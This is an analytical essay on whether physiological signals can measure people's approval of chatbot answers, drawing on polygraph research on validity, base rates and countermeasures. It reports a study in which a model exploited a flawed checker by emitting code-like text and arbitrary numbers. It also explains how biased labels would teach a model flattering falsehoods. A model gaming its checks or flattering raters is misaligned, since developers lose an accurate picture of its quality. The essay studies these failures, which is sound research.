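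Field studies nearly always check polygraph results against a confession, from the suspect or from someone else involved. Honts and colleagues admit this and call it a weakness. Iacono points out that police typically use the polygraph when they have no other strong evidence. They test suspects until one fails, then press that person to confess. If an innocent person fails, the police may stop looking for anyone else, and there is usually no confession. There is usually none when a guilty person passes either, so researchers who rely on confessions usually miss both kinds of error.

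A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the machine detects only whether a person's hands sweat easily, which is true of half the guilty and half the innocent. Police use it in 1,600 theft cases, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. They test the two in random order and stop as soon as one fails. Half the guilty suspects who fail confess under questioning, and no innocent suspect ever does. Of the guilty suspects who pass, 2% later confess for reasons unrelated to the test.

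In 800 cases the police happen to test the guilty suspect first. Of these suspects, 400 fail and 200 confess. In the other 800 cases the police start with the innocent suspect, and 400 of those pass. The police then test the guilty suspect in each of those 400 cases, and 200 fail and 100 confess. These 100 confessions also clear the innocent suspects in the same cases, who had already passed. The late confessions add a few cases in which the test was partly or wholly wrong.

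| Result | All tests | Tests that a confession confirms or refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed | 600 | 300 |
| Guilty, passed | 600 | 12 |
| Innocent, passed | 600 | 108 |
| Innocent, failed | 600 | 4 |
| Share correct | 50% | 96% |

A researcher who studies the 424 tests in the last column will report that the machine is right 96% of the time, even though it cannot distinguish thieves from other people. A second examiner who scores the recordings without knowing the case will not discover the problem, because both examiners see the same signs of sweating. Iacono reports that blind rescoring usually matches the original scores closely.

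Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, describes a real example of this, Murray's 1989 study of 552 criminal suspects. The examiners judged 239 of them deceptive and pressed them to confess. Of these, 104 confessed, and other people's confessions cleared three more. Nobody pressed the 313 who passed, but other people's confessions cleared 18 of them. Murray counted three known errors in 552 tests and reported an accuracy of 99.4%. But confessions had settled only 125 cases, and Murray assumed that the test was right about the other 427. Ruscio points out that the police might have done just as well by tossing a coin to decide whom to interrogate.

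The real polygraph beats chance in experiments where the truth is certain, and no reviewer claims that it is as bad as the sweaty-hands machine. The National Research Council gives a milder example, in which a test catches 200 of 300 guilty suspects, or 67%. If 30% of those who fail the test confess, and 10% of those who pass, researchers get 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. Among those who confessed, the test seems to have caught 60 out of 70, or 86%.

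Attempts to measure the actual bias have given conflicting results. Iacono describes a study, conducted with his colleague Patrick, of Canadian police cases where the polygraph test had produced no confession but later police work had. In these cases the test was right about only 57% of innocent suspects. Since the police mostly kept investigating when nobody had clearly failed, this selection should, if anything, have made the test look better at clearing the innocent. The study could not measure how well the test caught the guilty, because the police had usually stopped investigating once somebody failed.

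*Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) compared guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators caught by other means, and found no difference in how readily the polygraph detected the two groups. This is evidence against a large bias in the accuracy figures for guilty suspects. The comparison doesn't show how often innocent people fail, and a failed test may also have encouraged investigators to look for the other evidence.

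Honts and colleagues also cite two studies that avoid confessions by testing people in pairs. The idea is to find two people who contradict each other about the same facts, so that one of them must be lying. If the test is right with probability p for each person, and its errors are independent, it will give the two people opposite results with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If 82% of pairs get opposite results, the formula gives an accuracy (p) of 0.9 without anyone needing to know who lied. The two studies gave correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, both above the 0.71 average for field studies. But an examiner who has just failed one of the pair has a good reason to pass the other. An examiner who guessed the first result and reversed it for the second would always produce opposite results, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) dispute estimates of this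 kind in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*.

A better criterion is a fact that researchers can look up regardless of the test result. At Atlanta's airport, examiners asked applicants for security jobs about matters including past convictions and bankruptcies, and researchers analysed 769 of the tests. The area under the curve was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the committee examined. The study had flaws, including scoring by general impression, so it is weak evidence that accuracy falls when the criterion improves. But it shows that such a criterion is sometimes available outside the laboratory.

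### Ratings as the answer key

Approval leaves no public record, and experimenters cannot assign it to people the way they assign the role of thief in a mock crime. Developers therefore train decoders on some ratings and test them on others. A decoder that agrees with 80% of the held-back ratings can predict ratings fairly well, but this comparison cannot show whether it is a better guide to approval than the ratings are.

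Suppose raters misreport their approval of 10 answers in 100. Checked against their ratings, a perfect measure of approval would score 90%, while a decoder that reproduced every rating, including the misreports, would score 100%. A developer who chose by score would choose the worse measure of approval.

A decoder can still sometimes be more accurate than the ratings it learned from. If the ten wrong ratings were slips of the finger, their recordings have nothing in common, and with enough data the decoder will mostly learn the pattern that accompanies the correct ratings. But if raters praised ten polite answers that bored them, the ten recordings may well share a pattern, and all ten are labelled "approves". The decoder will then learn to treat polite boredom as approval. Insincere praise is one of the problems that bodily measures are supposed to solve, but the developer's test will count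 this error as correct because the held-back ratings contain the same mistake.

Researchers can also raise the apparent accuracy by leaving out difficult cases. The National Research Council criticises three US government studies of a test for spies for this. When someone who was telling the truth failed, the examiner questioned them further, and the researchers could remove them from the study if there was an innocent explanation for their reaction. Nobody looked for reasons to remove liars who had failed. If 30 of 100 truthful people fail and the researchers remove half of those 30, the false alarm rate falls from 30% to 15 out of 85, or about 18%, without any change in the test.

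The image study likewise left out mixed reactions, though it treated satisfied and unsatisfied viewers alike. If a decoder is right about 80% of clear reactions and 55% of mixed ones, and 30% of everyday reactions are mixed, its accuracy will fall from 80% on clear reactions to 72.5% in everyday use (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 55). According to the National Research Council, medical tests often show the same decline because their developers first try them on patients who are plainly ill or well.

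The most serious problem is how to interpret disagreements between the decoder's reading of the body and the person's rating. Suppose they differ on 20 answers out of 100. The ratings may all be correct and the decoder right 80% of the time, or the decoder may be perfect and the raters may have misreported their approval of 20 answers. Either case would produce the same data, as would any mix of decoder errors and misreports that adds up to 20. Collecting a million more pairs of ratings and recordings would measure the disagreement rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether the decoder or the raters were right.

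### What a measure adds to what is already known

A test can also look accurate because the examiner's verdict reflects what they had already been told about the case. In 1986 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked three polygraph firms to find out which of four employees had stolen a camera from a photography magazine, though there had been no theft. The programme hinted to each firm that a different employee might be responsible. Ruscio recounts that every examiner found the named employee deceptive, cleared the others, and was completely confident.

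If the hints had been correct, all three examiners would have looked highly accurate while adding nothing. Accuracy therefore differs from incremental validity, which is the improvement over a judgment made without the measure. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on the incremental validity of polygraph tests, but its committee suggested a way to test it. Researchers could replace the suspect's recording with one from another person listening to the same questions in a different room. An examiner who did equally well with the wrong recording would be getting no information from the suspect's physiological responses. The committee found no study that had tried this on real suspects. The study of human-robot collaboration followed the same logic when it shuffled EEG among samples.

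Honts and colleagues compare the polygraph with ordinary people's judgments of who is lying, which are right about 54% of the time. The polygraph is far more informative. They calculate that if 66% of the people tested are guilty, a truthful result carries about nine times as much information as a layperson's belief that someone is truthful. But an investigator has the case file and the alibi as well as an impression of the suspect, and needs to know how much the polygraph adds to all of these.

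Grubin and Vrij also disagree about the right comparison. Grubin compared probation areas that used polygraph tests on sex offenders with areas that did not, and found roughly five times as many relevant new disclosures where officers used the tests. Vrij replies, in CREST's debate, that good interviewing also produces disclosures, and that the polygraph has an advantage because it comes last. He argues that a further interview after the polygraph would also bring out something new. A fair comparison would give the areas without polygraph tests an extra interview of the same length.

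For bodily measures of approval, the closest thing to a measurement of incremental validity is the gain from EEG over text alone. The 3.6 points that Harada and Oseki gained with film reviews removed around a sixth of the decoder's errors, which could be worth having if the recordings were cheap. But their readers had stated no preferences, so the experiment cannot show what EEG adds to a rating. A developer who considers buying headsets for paid raters needs to know this quantity:

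$$\text{gain} = A(\text{text, rating, signal}) - A(\text{text, rating})$$

Here A is how accurately a program predicts an independent criterion of approval. If the developer uses the rating itself as the criterion, the second term is already 100%, because the program only has to copy the rating. The gain then cannot be above zero, however good the signal is.

With an independent criterion, a signal that is less accurate than the ratings can still be useful. Suppose 1,000 answers have a trustworthy criterion, which the ratings match on 900 answers and the decoder on 850. The ratings and the decoder disagree on 150 answers, and the rating is right on 100 of them. Letting the decoder overrule the rater would raise the number of errors from 100 to 150. But if the developer sends the 150 disputed answers to a second rater, a third of them have wrong ratings, compared with about 6% of the rest.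 The second rater finds half of all the errors by looking at 15% of the answers. The signal can be far less accurate for this use than for overruling people, though the developer still needs the criterion to find out whether it works.

### Where an independent criterion could come from

The developer can plant defects in answers, such as a wrong date or an error in a calculation, and so know for certain which answers are worse without relying on ratings. The informative cases are those in which the rater clicks "good" anyway. Suppose raters approve 100 answers with a planted defect and 100 without one, and the decoder flags 30 of the first hundred and 10 of the second. The signal then contains information about the defects that the ratings left out.

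Planted defects have the same weakness as staged thefts, because raters may react differently to an obvious mistake in a test answer than to a slightly misleading paragraph in ordinary use. A planted defect also doesn't establish that the rater disapproves of the answer. If a rater overlooks a wrong date and approves, a decoder that reports approval is correct about the rater even though the answer is flawed.

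The developer could also put money at stake by asking raters which of two chatbots should help them with a paid task and basing their bonus on how well the task goes. Raters who had praised a chatbot out of politeness would lose money if they chose it. The choice should reveal which chatbot they expect to be useful, but they might pick a competent one whose manner they dislike. Each choice also covers many answers at once, so the developer couldn't use it to check whether the decoder was right about a particular paragraph. Offering a real choice over every answer would be slow and expensive.

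Later behaviour is easier to collect. People cook the recipe or ignore it, keep the draft letter or rewrite it, and return to the chatbot or leave. They do most of these things without trying to please anybody, but they also do them for reasons other than approval. Someone may abandon a good recipe because the shop had no lentils, or return every day to a chatbot that wastes their time.

Whether a measure looks successful can depend on which behaviour it is checked against, as in Grubin and Vrij's debate about polygraph testing of sex offenders. Testing looks successful if the criterion is how much offenders disclose. Vrij argues that the criterion should be whether they offend again, and says that testing has no effect on that. Similarly, a bodily measure of approval could be good at predicting which answers keep people reading but bad at predicting which ones they still find useful a month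 later.

Later behaviour can be biased in the same way as confessions. Suppose the decoder detects displeasure, the chatbot rewrites its answer, and the user keeps the new version. The developer might count this as proof that the user disliked the first answer, but the user might have kept that one too if the chatbot hadn't changed it. When the decoder detects approval, the chatbot leaves its answer alone, so the user has no second version to compare it with. To avoid this bias, developers can do what the National Research Council suggests for polygraph research, and file the results away without acting on them until the truth is known. This is easier for a developer than for the police, who may let a criminal escape if they ignore a result.

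A second rating, given the next day after reflection, comes closest to what most developers presumably mean by approval. It can expose errors caused by haste or first impressions, but the rater may remember the first rating and want to seem consistent, or may still want to please an employer. Collecting the second rating anonymously, through an organisation that does not employ the rater, would remove some of that pressure. A changed rating is also ambiguous. The first rating may have been wrong when it was given, or the rater may have since changed their mind, in which case the first rating and the physiological recording from that day were both right at the time.

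None of these criteria is perfect, but an imperfect one can be enough if its mistakes are independent of the others. Suppose a rating, a decoder and a later choice each give a yes-or-no answer about approval, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. Let s be the share of answers on which two of them agree. The accuracy p of the decoder then follows from the three rates of agreement:

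$$2p - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2s_{\text{rating, decoder}} - 1)\,(2s_{\text{decoder, choice}} - 1)}{2s_{\text{rating, choice}} - 1}}$$

Suppose the rating and the decoder agree on 74% of answers, the decoder and the choice on 65%, and the rating and the choice on 70%. The right-hand side is then 0.6, and the decoder is 80% accurate. The same method gives 90% for the rating and 75% for the choice. So even though the choice is wrong a quarter of the time, using it as a criterion can show that the rating is more accurate than the decoder. Ratings and recordings alone could not show this, however many were collected.

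Like the paired polygraph tests, the method relies on the two measures making independent errors. A decoder trained on ratings repeats some of the raters' systematic mistakes, so the decoder and the raters agree too often and both look more accurate than they are. A developer could reduce this overlap by training the decoder on anonymous ratings, or on reactions to planted defects, and then comparing it with ordinary ratings from people who have a reason to be polite.

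### When there is no rating to beat

Much of this difficulty disappears if the decoder only has to estimate the rating a person would have given, as when the user has advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cannot press a button. Agreement with ratings is then the right criterion, and the user's occasional insincerity hardly matters.

The developer would still have to check the decoder on people like the intended users, not just healthy volunteers. Someone who is losing the ability to speak or type could supply ratings while they still can, and someone who can move only their eyes could supply them slowly. For a person who cannot respond at all, there may be no way to find out whether the decoder works. A fair test would also compare the decoder with a program that sees only the request and the image, rather than with guessing.

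Healthy users also leave most of a chatbot's answers unrated. A developer could ask a volunteer with a headset to rate every tenth answer and let the decoder estimate the other nine ratings. The decoder would have to do better than a reward model that reads the text, which can estimate the same ratings at almost no cost. Because the volunteer would keep rating answers, the developer could repeat this comparison every week and drop the headset if it stopped helping.

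## Why the base rate decides what a positive result means

Suppose a developer has used a trustworthy criterion to measure a decoder's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and the decoder then flags an answer as disliked. The developer still cannot tell from those two figures how likely it is that the rater disliked the answer, because that also depends on how often raters dislike answers. Polygraph examiners have the same problem when they test thousands of government employees, nearly all of whom are innocent.

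### How much an alarm is worth

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. To calculate it for N answers, let b be the base rate of dislike. Raters dislike bN answers, and a decoder with sensitivity s flags sbN of them. Raters are content with the other (1 − b)N. A decoder with specificity c clears a share c of these and wrongly flags the rest, which is (1 − c)(1 − b)N answers. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

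$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, the calculation that showed how frightened innocent suspects weaken a polygraph verdict. The effect of the base rate is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{1-c}$$

The fraction with s and c depends only on the decoder, while the fraction with b depends only on the share of answers that are disliked. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the decoder's fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so an alarm multiplies the odds of dislike by four. That raises even odds to 4 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 1,000 only to 1 to 250, in which case the alarm is almost certainly false.

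### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A National Research Council committee worked through a hypothetical case of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an area under the curve of 0.90, which is better than the committee expected of real screening. The committee also worked through a case in which 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half of them are guilty. Polygraph studies often have about that proportion of guilty participants.

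| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies among employees who fail | Guilty among suspects who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 340 | 1.4% | 94% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% | 98% |

With the sensitive cut-off, the test catches most of the spies, but about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy caught. An agency that cannot accept this can use the strict cut-off, which requires a stronger reaction to fail someone. Only 41 people then fail, but 39 of them are innocent, and eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

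False alarms on this scale cause harm. The National Research Council recounts that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers practically suspended, some for years. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the news release accompanying the committee's findings, gives two reasons for not relying on the polygraph to screen employees: the test is probably less accurate when examiners have no specific incident to ask about, and very few of the people tested are guilty.

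A higher base rate would reduce false alarms much more than a more accurate test would. According to the National Research Council, if 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, a test that catches 80% of spies and has an area under the curve of 0.80 produces about 450 false alarms for each one it catches. Raising the area to 0.90 would be a large improvement by the standards of polygraph research, but would still leave about 200. If 1 employee in 10 were a spy, the less accurate test would produce only about four.

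The percentage of correct results doesn't show any of this. In the screening example, it rises from 84% at the sensitive cut-off to 99.5% at the strict one, even though the strict cut-off misses most of the spies. It would be higher still, at 99.9%, if the agency tested nobody and declared everyone innocent.

A pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. With the strict cut-off, it lowers the chance that they are one only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the committee found that security officials widely believed a pass clears a person of suspicion. In practice, agencies seemed to use fairly strict cut-offs. In one set of 8,784 tests by the US Department of Defense, only 290 people reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied for 15 years while working for the FBI, would probably have passed three such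 tests in that time.

The base rate also depends on what counts as guilt. The US Department of Energy's screening programme flagged 85 of the first 2,000 people it tested, and all 85 then admitted a minor security lapse. The National Research Council had often heard that nearly everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor lapse, so the examiners might have obtained the same admissions from 85 people who had passed. The admissions therefore don't prove that the test was highly accurate, though some officials thought they did. If the programme was looking for spies, all 85 were false alarms, unless any of them was also hiding something more serious. A developer who inspects flagged answers could make the same mistake, since almost any answer has some flaw if you look hard enough. The developer should also inspect answers that the decoder did not flag, without knowing which ones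 were flagged.

### What happens as bad answers become rarer

Suppose raters dislike 5% of a chatbot's answers, and a decoder has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Out of 1,000 answers, raters dislike 50, and the decoder flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 950, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17%, are correct. On a laboratory set with 500 liked and 500 disliked answers, the same decoder would produce 400 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 80% would be correct. The image study used a roughly balanced set.

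The alarms become less reliable as the chatbot improves, even if the decoder stays exactly the same:

| Answers disliked | Correct alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 200 | 0.4% |

The bottom rows matter most for serious faults, such as dangerous medical advice, which a good chatbot should produce very rarely. If raters dislike 1% of answers, a decoder with 80% sensitivity would need 99.8% specificity for 80% of its alarms to be correct. No decoder in the EEG and gaze studies came close to that specificity.

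Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note a similar dependence in automatic code checkers in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The share of a checker's approvals that are correct can change simply because the model being trained writes better or worse programs.

The decoder itself may also get worse as models improve, because their remaining faults are often harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. If a decoder's sensitivity also fell to 17% while its specificity stayed at 80%, its fraction in the odds formula would be 0.17/0.2 = 0.85. An alarm would then slightly lower the probability that the rater disliked the answer.

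### Why a cut-off of 0.5 stops fitting

Developers often treat any probability above 0.5 as a positive result. This is sensible if the decoder learned from a balanced set and will work on one. Let p be the probability of dislike that such a decoder reports, and assume that p is accurate for balanced data. When the base rate is b, the real probability q follows from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

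If raters dislike 5% of answers, a decoder's reported probability of 0.5 that a rater dislikes an answer corresponds to a real probability of 0.05. That is the same as the base rate, so the recording has added no information. The reported probability has to reach 0.95 before the real one reaches 0.5. If raters dislike only 1% of answers, it has to reach 0.99.

The image-generation system used this cut-off to decide when to rewrite a prompt. Users disliked 97% of the first images from Stable Diffusion XL and 35% of those from GPT-4o. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, about 99% of rewrites would be correct for Stable Diffusion XL, but only 68% for GPT-4o. If users disliked only 5% of a future generator's first images, about five out of six rewrites would replace an image the user liked, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

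A cut-off of 0.5 is also appropriate only if a missed fault does as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the developer should act whenever the real probability of dislike is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm is the same whether the developer acts (0.9 × 1) or not (0.1 × 9). For the decoder trained on balanced data, this threshold corresponds to a reported probability of 0.68 when raters dislike 5% of answers, and 0.92 when they dislike 1%. The National Research Council recommends a similar adjustment for lie tests, with a lower cut-off where guilt is common and a higher one where it is rare.

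### Training needs averages, not verdicts

Developers have a good answer to most of these concerns. Training combines many judgments and doesn't require knowing whether any single one is correct, so many unreliable readings may be as useful as a few reliable ones.

The cost of the errors is easy to calculate if they are random. Record each comparison of answers A and B as +1 if the rater prefers A and −1 if the rater prefers B. Now suppose the decoder flips each label with probability e, regardless of what the answers say or who reads them. For a true label y, the average recorded label is

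$$(1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y$$

So if the true labels average m, the recorded ones average (1 − 2e)m. The signal is weaker but still points in the right direction as long as e is below one half. When raters are nearly evenly split, the average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/√n. The signal divided by its standard error is then

$$(1-2e)\,m\,\sqrt{n}$$

To keep this ratio the same as with perfect labels, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. A decoder that is 80% accurate has e = 0.2 and needs about 2.8 times as many. At 64%, the accuracy Chang and colleagues reached with mouse movements and gaze, it needs about 13 times as many. At 55%, it needs 100 times as many. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a guarantee for training on flipped preferences in which the required number of labels grows at the same rate,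 up to a logarithmic factor.

Collecting thirteen times as many labels may be practical if the recording runs in the background while people use a chatbot anyway, but it is not worthwhile if each label requires a paid rater to wear a headset, because the rater could click instead.

The factor 1 − 2e does not depend on the base rate. If the decoder makes the two kinds of error at different rates, the factor becomes s + c − 1, known as Youden's index, which does not depend on the base rate either. A decoder can therefore rank two models correctly even when 83% of its alarms are false.

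When faults are rare, averaging a decoder's output takes many more answers than averaging perfect labels. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model has halved the share of disliked answers, from 5% to 2.5%. With perfect labels, the difference would reach twice its standard error with about 460 answers from each model. A decoder with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag 23% of the old model's answers and 21.5% of the new one's, so the developer would need about 6,100 answers from each. That is 13 times as many, compared with about 2.8 times if both models' shares were close to half. The increase is larger for rare faults because most of the alarms are false and their number varies by chance.

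### Evidence from corrupted rewards

Researchers have deliberately corrupted labels to test how much random error training can tolerate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of the labels randomised was still about 80% accurate on a benchmark with clean labels. Accuracy was 76% with half the labels randomised and 72% with three quarters, and fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when all of them were.

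A model can also learn directly from corrupted rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common training method in which a model answers each question several times and training favours the answers with above-average rewards. They found that when the reward errors are random, the outcome depends on Youden's index. Above zero, errors mainly slow the model's progress. At zero, the model drifts without improving, and below zero it gets steadily worse. When they used corrupted rewards to train a small language model to write Python programs, it switched from improving to deteriorating at an index of about zero, as they had predicted.

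Plesner and colleagues also trained a model to write programs, and inverted the rewards for all its attempts at randomly chosen problems. With rewards inverted for up to 20% of the problems, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, but they ran the training only a few times at each setting, so the true losses could be larger. Gupta and Joshi describe a model learning mathematics that still rose from about 5% to 72% correct with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

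In the mathematics experiments, however, a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting the rewards of individual attempts did more harm than inverting whole groups, and a rate of only 10% lowered performance by three to five points. A decoder that reads each answer separately would make the more harmful kind of error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce alignment performance by 30%.

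None of these experiments used physiological measures of approval. In the programming and mathematics experiments, the researchers could also check every answer, so they knew exactly how many errors they had introduced.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The reply works only for random errors. Suppose a decoder mislabels 20% of comparisons at random. The signal then keeps 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its strength on every topic. Now suppose a fifth of the comparisons are between an unwelcome truth and a flattering falsehood, and the decoder gets 80% of these wrong but only 5% of the others. The overall error rate is still 20%. The signal keeps 0.9 of its strength on ordinary comparisons, but on unwelcome truths the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The negative sign means the labels favor the flattering falsehood, so collecting more of them would make the model learn flattery more reliably.

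Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how much the pattern of errors can matter. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that knew the right answers but made errors that the researchers chose. Random errors delayed learning, but the models still reached a similar level. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model that solved 85.6% of the problems with a perfect checker solved 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the model learned to write something like computer code and then give an arbitrary number.

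The collapse could happen even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start of training, so a developer who measured only the initial error rate would have had no warning. Some systematic errors were less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as usual.

Human preference labels also contain errors that depend on the content. Xu and colleagues argue that the chance of a flipped preference varies with the length of the answers, how hard they are to understand and how close they are in quality. They propose estimating this chance for each pair during training. Training then ignores pairs with a 50% chance of being flipped and can reverse a label that is probably wrong. A developer could try the same with a decoder, but would need some trustworthy labels to find out where the decoder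 makes mistakes.

Corrections designed for random errors can fail when the errors depend on what is being labelled. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tied label errors to features of the behaviour being labelled. A leading noise-resistant method then performed much worse in some simulated control tasks. A method with no correction did better in most settings.

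### What pooling raters can and cannot do

Errors may also depend on the person. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph test the way examiners expect liars to react. If a decoder misreads one group of raters in a consistent direction, recruiting more people from that group will not correct the error.

Even random errors can change which answer wins if they are more common in one group. Suppose half the raters are young and prefer answer A by 60% to 40%, and half are old and prefer answer B by 70% to 30%. Overall, 55% prefer B. The decoder mislabels 10% of young raters' preferences and 40% of old raters', perhaps because older people's signals are weaker. Young raters' margin for A shrinks from 20 points to 16, and old raters' margin for B shrinks from 40 points to 8. In the pooled labels, 52% prefer A, so the developer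 trains the model on the minority's preference. Weighting each group's labels by its error rate would correct this, but only if the developer has measured the two error rates separately.

Pooling also helps less when raters' errors are related. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine, and no number of raters is worth more than ten. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, carried only about two effective votes. A developer who reads every rater with the same decoder should expect some correlation too, because whatever misleads the decoder about one reader will often mislead it about the next.

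*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. It considers a system that learns over K rounds and receives M independent labels in each. For any learning method there is a task on which the total reward it loses, compared with the best possible behaviour, is at least about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{dHK}{M}},\; \omega\right\}$$

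where d and H describe how complex and how long the task is. The other quantity, ω, is the total amount by which the labels depart from true preferences over all the rounds. More labels reduce the square root, but they do nothing to reduce ω.

### When one alarm counts

Averaging doesn't help a system that acts on a single reading. The 17% from the earlier example applies when a chatbot withdraws an answer because its user's brain waves suggest dislike, or when a developer lets the decoder override one person's rating.

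Judging whether individual raters are sincere is even riskier. Suppose 2% of paid raters routinely praise answers they dislike, and a developer uses a decoder with 80% sensitivity and specificity to find them. Only about 8% of the raters it flags would be insincere, so a developer who dismissed the flagged raters would mostly be dismissing honest ones. Employee screening has the same problem, with higher stakes.

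Several weak alarms can add up to strong evidence if their errors are independent. When raters dislike 5% of answers, the odds of dislike start at 1 to 19, and each alarm multiplies them by four. If three raters read the same answer and the decoder raises an alarm for all three, the odds become 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. A chatbot talking with one person has only one rater. Measuring that person again may just repeat the error, because an answer that surprised them probably affected every signal at once.

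Doctors often screen patients with imperfect tests, usually because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council points out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and advises agencies that use it for screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. A chatbot can investigate easily by asking the user whether the answer was what they wanted. If it asked after each of the 230 alarms in the earlier example, and users replied honestly, it would find 40 disliked answers. Asking after 230 randomly chosen answers would find about 12. The developer should still have it ask about a few unflagged answers, because the replies would show how common dislike currently is and where to set the cut-off.

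## How people change their own signals

Asking the user is a good follow-up only if the user answers honestly. A physiological recording is supposed to work without honesty, but people can change what it shows. Lie detection researchers call a deliberate attempt to alter a test result a countermeasure, and they have measured how well several kinds work. Signals also change unintentionally, for example when someone is tired or has started a new medicine.

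### Two ways to shrink a difference

Every comparison test scores the difference between two reactions:

$$D = R_{\text{critical}} - R_{\text{control}}$$

The critical item is the question about the crime or the true detail of it, and the control is whatever the examiner compares it with. A thief who reacts with a strength of 8 to the critical item and 5 to the control fails. He would pass if his reaction to the critical item fell to 5 or his reaction to the control rose to 8. Most people probably find it easier to get worked up about something harmless than to stay calm about something that could send them to prison.

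Being agitated or calm throughout the test achieves little, because it affects reactions to both kinds of item alike. The thief has to treat the two kinds differently, which means knowing which is which. He can usually tell, because the accusation is easy to recognise in a comparison question test, and in a concealed information test he knows that he dropped a scarf, so every other item must be a control. Comparing a person's two reactions cancels out an innocent clerk's nervousness, but it also gives the thief a second way to pass. *Evidence of memory from brain data* identifies this comparison as a weakness of brain-wave tests too.

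Much less is known about lowering the critical reaction. The National Research Council reported in 2003 that people widely believed this could not work against the polygraph, but it found no studies of the question. The closest evidence comes from experiments with drugs. In one, a sedative made students with concealed knowledge harder to detect. A later experiment tested the same drug at the same dose, as well as two other drugs, and found that none of them had an effect.

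### What training achieves against the polygraph

For *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts et al. (1994) recruited 120 people from the general public and had 100 of them play the guilty party. The researchers trained 80 of the 100 to use either a physical or a mental countermeasure during the comparison questions. About half of the trained people beat the test. The two kinds of countermeasure worked equally well, and both were hard to detect by watching the person or with instruments.

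Concealed information tests are also vulnerable to countermeasures. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports a mock crime experiment with 40 people in which both types reduced accuracy, physical ones more than mental ones. The review *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* adds that mental countermeasures made skin conductance less informative in two studies but had no effect on the breathing measure, so a person who can change one signal at will may not be able to change them all.

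The National Research Council had reservations about this research. Most of the evidence that countermeasures work came from one group of researchers. The participants had little to lose, so the effect on real suspects could be larger or smaller. Few studies checked whether a countermeasure changed the reactions it was meant to change. Nobody had published a test of the people who worry security agencies most, those with a strong motive and months of preparation. The committee asked the relevant federal agencies for classified research on the subject but found none. It concluded that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph records, and that there was enough evidence "to justify concern that successful countermeasures may be learnable".

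People without training do much worse, although many try. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (2001), Honts, Amato and Gordon paid 192 people $15 an hour to take a polygraph test and promised each an extra dollar for passing. Half had first committed a staged theft. Of these 96 guilty participants, 86 later said they had tried to influence the result. Many had used mental tactics, such as telling themselves that the theft was only part of a study. Their scores were no better than those of the guilty participants who had tried nothing.

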